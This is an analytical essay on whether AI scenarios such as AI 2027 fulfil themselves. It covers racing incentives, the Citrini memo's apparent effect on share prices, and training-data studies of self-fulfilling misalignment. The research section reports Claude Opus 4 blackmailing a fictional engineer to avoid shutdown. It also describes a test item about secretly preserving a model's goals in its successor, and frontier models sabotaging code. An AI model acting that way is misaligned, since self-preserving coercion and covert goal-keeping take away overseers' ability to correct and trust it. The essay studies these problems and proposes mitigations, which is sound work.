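This problem affects some claims much more than others. OpenAI would almost certainly have had about $20 billion in revenue at the end of 2025 even if AI 2027 had never been published. But the scenario could plausibly affect whether companies improve their security or governments intervene. If a government steps in during 2027 because its officials read the scenario, the forecast will be wrong partly because the warning worked. The authors would still need evidence that the officials changed their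 plans after reading it, because otherwise they could call every failed prediction a success.

### Giving companies a reason to race

In AI 2027, the winner of the race may command a superintelligence or lose control of it. A company head who thinks only the first outcome is possible could finish the story wanting to move faster.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he loses a bit of sleep over the fear that AI companies will put AI 2027 in their pitches to investors and use the money to go faster. He also expects them to cite it to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or to a competitor that cares less.

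He argues that the companies would be rationalising what they already wanted to do and would cite something else if AI 2027 didn't exist, so he doubts that it much affects their fundraising or behaviour. He says he would feel silly warning everyone about a cliff but asking them not to talk about it in case the bus driver accelerates. He also thinks the benefits far outweigh the harm, because people who understand the danger may avoid it.

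The point about rationalising is convincing when applied to executives who have already decided to race, but less so for investors and officials hearing the argument for the first time. A scenario that can persuade the public to demand a slowdown can also persuade an investor to fund faster development. The bus in the analogy also has only one driver, whereas AI companies have rivals. An executive who sees the danger may still not slow down unless she expects the other companies to slow down too.

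Kokotajlo did not name any company that had used AI 2027 this way. Investor pitches are usually private, so a company could do this without outsiders finding out. For now, the objection is supported by a plausible motive but no documented case.

Much better evidence comes from the chip industry. Moore's law began as an observation about how quickly chips were improving and became a target. As Sarma and colleagues recount, the industry's trade association used it as the baseline for its technology road maps, and companies planned their research around it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate. However, AI 2027 gives companies nothing as easy to plan around as the single rate of improvement that chipmakers used for decades.

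Forecasts can also reinforce themselves without changing anyone's plans. Kokotajlo says it is an open secret that many people at AI companies expect something like AI 2027. If some of them got that view from forecasters like him, their agreement is not independent support for it.

### A fictional memo and a fall in share prices

The best-known case of a scenario apparently moving markets was about jobs and the economy, not superintelligence. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a fictional memo from June 2028 written with Alap Shah. In the story, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of white-collar workers, who can no longer spend as they did. Its main figures, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune, are American unemployment of 10.2% and a 38% fall in the S&P 500. The preface, reproduced in OODA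 Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

On the Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%, according to AP's *Financial Markets Wall Street* (2026). The Edge Singapore reported that the delivery company DoorDash and American Express each fell more than 6.5%, and that a fund holding software companies fell 4.8%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

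Monday's fall also had other causes. The Supreme Court had ruled against some of President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and he had responded with new ones. Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears and revived tariff angst* attributes the fall to both the ruling and fears about AI. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after Anthropic said its AI could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM machines. Investors had also been nervous about AI for weeks. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reports that on 12 February, ten days before the memo came out, investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. The S&P 500 fell 1.6% that day, more than it fell on the Monday.

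The timing doesn't settle the question either. In *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a note written that day for a brokerage, Sosnick (2026) observed that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before fears about AI took over. Investors already knew about the tariffs when trading began, but they had also had since Sunday to read the memo, so the delay doesn't favor either explanation.

The pattern of losses is more informative. Newsquawk (2026), a market news service, noted that the memo had singled out payments, software and private credit as exposed, and that all three sectors fell. Tariffs do not easily explain a large fall in a payments company's share price. The memo probably influenced what some already anxious investors sold that day, but nobody can say how much of the 1% fall it caused. A better test would follow share prices for several weeks and compare companies the memo named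 with similar companies it left out.

A scenario can also move share prices without making its story come true. Fortune (2026) reported warnings that panic selling set off by unverified online stories could slow economic growth. A severe enough panic might cause a recession something like the one in the memo. But the 1% fall was far smaller than the memo's 38%, and lower share prices don't make AI agents better at replacing office workers.

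Nobody could run even this weak check on AI 2027, which came out on 3 April 2025, the day after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs. The tariffs set off a worldwide panic, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Any effect of the scenario on share prices would be impossible to separate from the effect of the tariffs.

### What language models learn from stories about AI

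During pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant. If much of that text shows AI systems lying and seizing power, a model told that it is an AI may predict that it should do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns), far fewer than leading commercial models have. The researchers trained the baseline model on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mostly ordinary web text. For another model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. They also gave some models extra AI-written documents in which an AI faces a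 high-stakes choice and behaves either badly or well. These documents included mock research papers, news articles and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the text when the researchers added them throughout training.

The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including AI 2027. In AI 2027, an AI called Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. In the corresponding question, a model chooses between building a successor that follows the developers' goals and building one that secretly preserves the model's own goals.

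The following figures are for the 2,671 questions whose situations also appeared in the extra documents. They give the share of misaligned answers before and after the later training, when the researchers told the model it was an AI:

| Text about AI | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 27% |
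| Bad behaviour added in the last tenth | 67% | 47% |
| Bad behaviour added at the very end | 74% | 48% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 12% |

The text about AI that a model is trained on clearly affects its answers, and part of the effect survives later training. Adding stories of AI behaving badly throughout initial training slightly increased misaligned answers at first, but after further training this model did better than the baseline. Only the models given these stories late in initial training stayed worse than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

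A published scenario mostly reaches models as part of ordinary web text, so the closest comparison is probably the model trained on bad stories throughout. That result gives little reason to think that one more frightening scenario would make a finished model worse. One scenario would also add relatively little text. If AI 2027 ran to 50,000 tokens and a training set contained 1,000 copies, they would total 50 million tokens, about a hundredth of the bad-behaviour text the researchers added during pretraining.

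The researchers also tested the models on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. Before later training, the baseline model and the model trained on bad stories throughout both chose the misaligned answer 40% of the time. The rate was between 60% and 68% when the bad stories were added late, and 6% when good stories were added throughout. The researchers trained each model only once, and choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world.

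Anthropic has studied the problem in much larger models. In a 2025 test, its Claude Opus 4 model blackmailed a fictional engineer in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". In the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. They think safety training had covered mainly chat, so in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction. As evidence, they report that a model behaved worse when the AI in the test was not named Claude.

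They also trained models on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. This cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, models that started with a similar advantage kept it through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward good behaviour. These results don't prove that bad stories caused the blackmail, because this training could have reduced it even if it had another cause. To test that, the researchers would have to remove the science fiction from the training data and train the model again.

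The two groups also disagree about fiction. Tice and colleagues got poor results from gentler stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and suspect that small models learn little from text that is mostly plot and scenery. Kutasov and colleagues used larger models and stories that explained the AI's reasons.

Scenarios about superintelligence could matter more in future. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a concern from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because what they have read about superhuman AI is much more negative. Nobody has tested this on a superhuman model.

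### Whether Kokotajlo's reply is enough

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that a company is "basically screwed" if its AI will take over because it read stories about AI takeovers. He compares this situation to finding raccoons living inside a rocket. Someone should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board the rocket afterwards. Similarly, he thinks developers should remove AI 2027 from their training data but still not trust the AI.

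The experiments support his view on trust. The model trained on very little text about AI still gave misaligned answers 31% of the time. Fixing one behaviour that may have come from stories did not make the models safe either. Anthropic says that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have never used blackmail in its test, but *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

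But his reply covers what a careful developer should do, and the worry is about careless ones. In his own scenario, OpenBrain keeps using an AI it has good reason to distrust. If real companies do the same, even a small increase in bad behaviour could matter. The better defence of publishing is that developers can easily counteract the stories by adding good examples, which worked much better than removing discussion of AI.

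### Precautions that cost little

The evidence is strongest for training data, where researchers changed the text and measured the result, although nobody has isolated the effect of a single scenario. The Citrini case comes next, with one day of prices and several competing explanations. The evidence that AI scenarios encourage racing is weakest, but that effect could do the most damage, so publishers shouldn't wait for proof before taking a few simple precautions:

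- Put a unique string of characters on every page and ask AI developers to exclude text that contains it. This won't catch reviews or summaries, and developers have to cooperate.
- Include a branch in which an AI considers deceiving its developers and decides against it, with its reasons. Many of the good-behaviour documents that Tice and colleagues used did this. The branch should be one the writers find plausible.
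- Give a rough probability in the opening lines. The words "a scenario, not a prediction" don't tell an investor whether the odds are one in three or one in a thousand.
- Record two probabilities for events that readers could affect, one assuming that nobody acts on the scenario and one allowing for the response the writers expect.
- Keep a public list of companies and officials who cite the scenario, and what they use it to justify. If one of them cites it as a reason to skip safety tests, the authors can object publicly, and researchers will have the documented case that is now missing.
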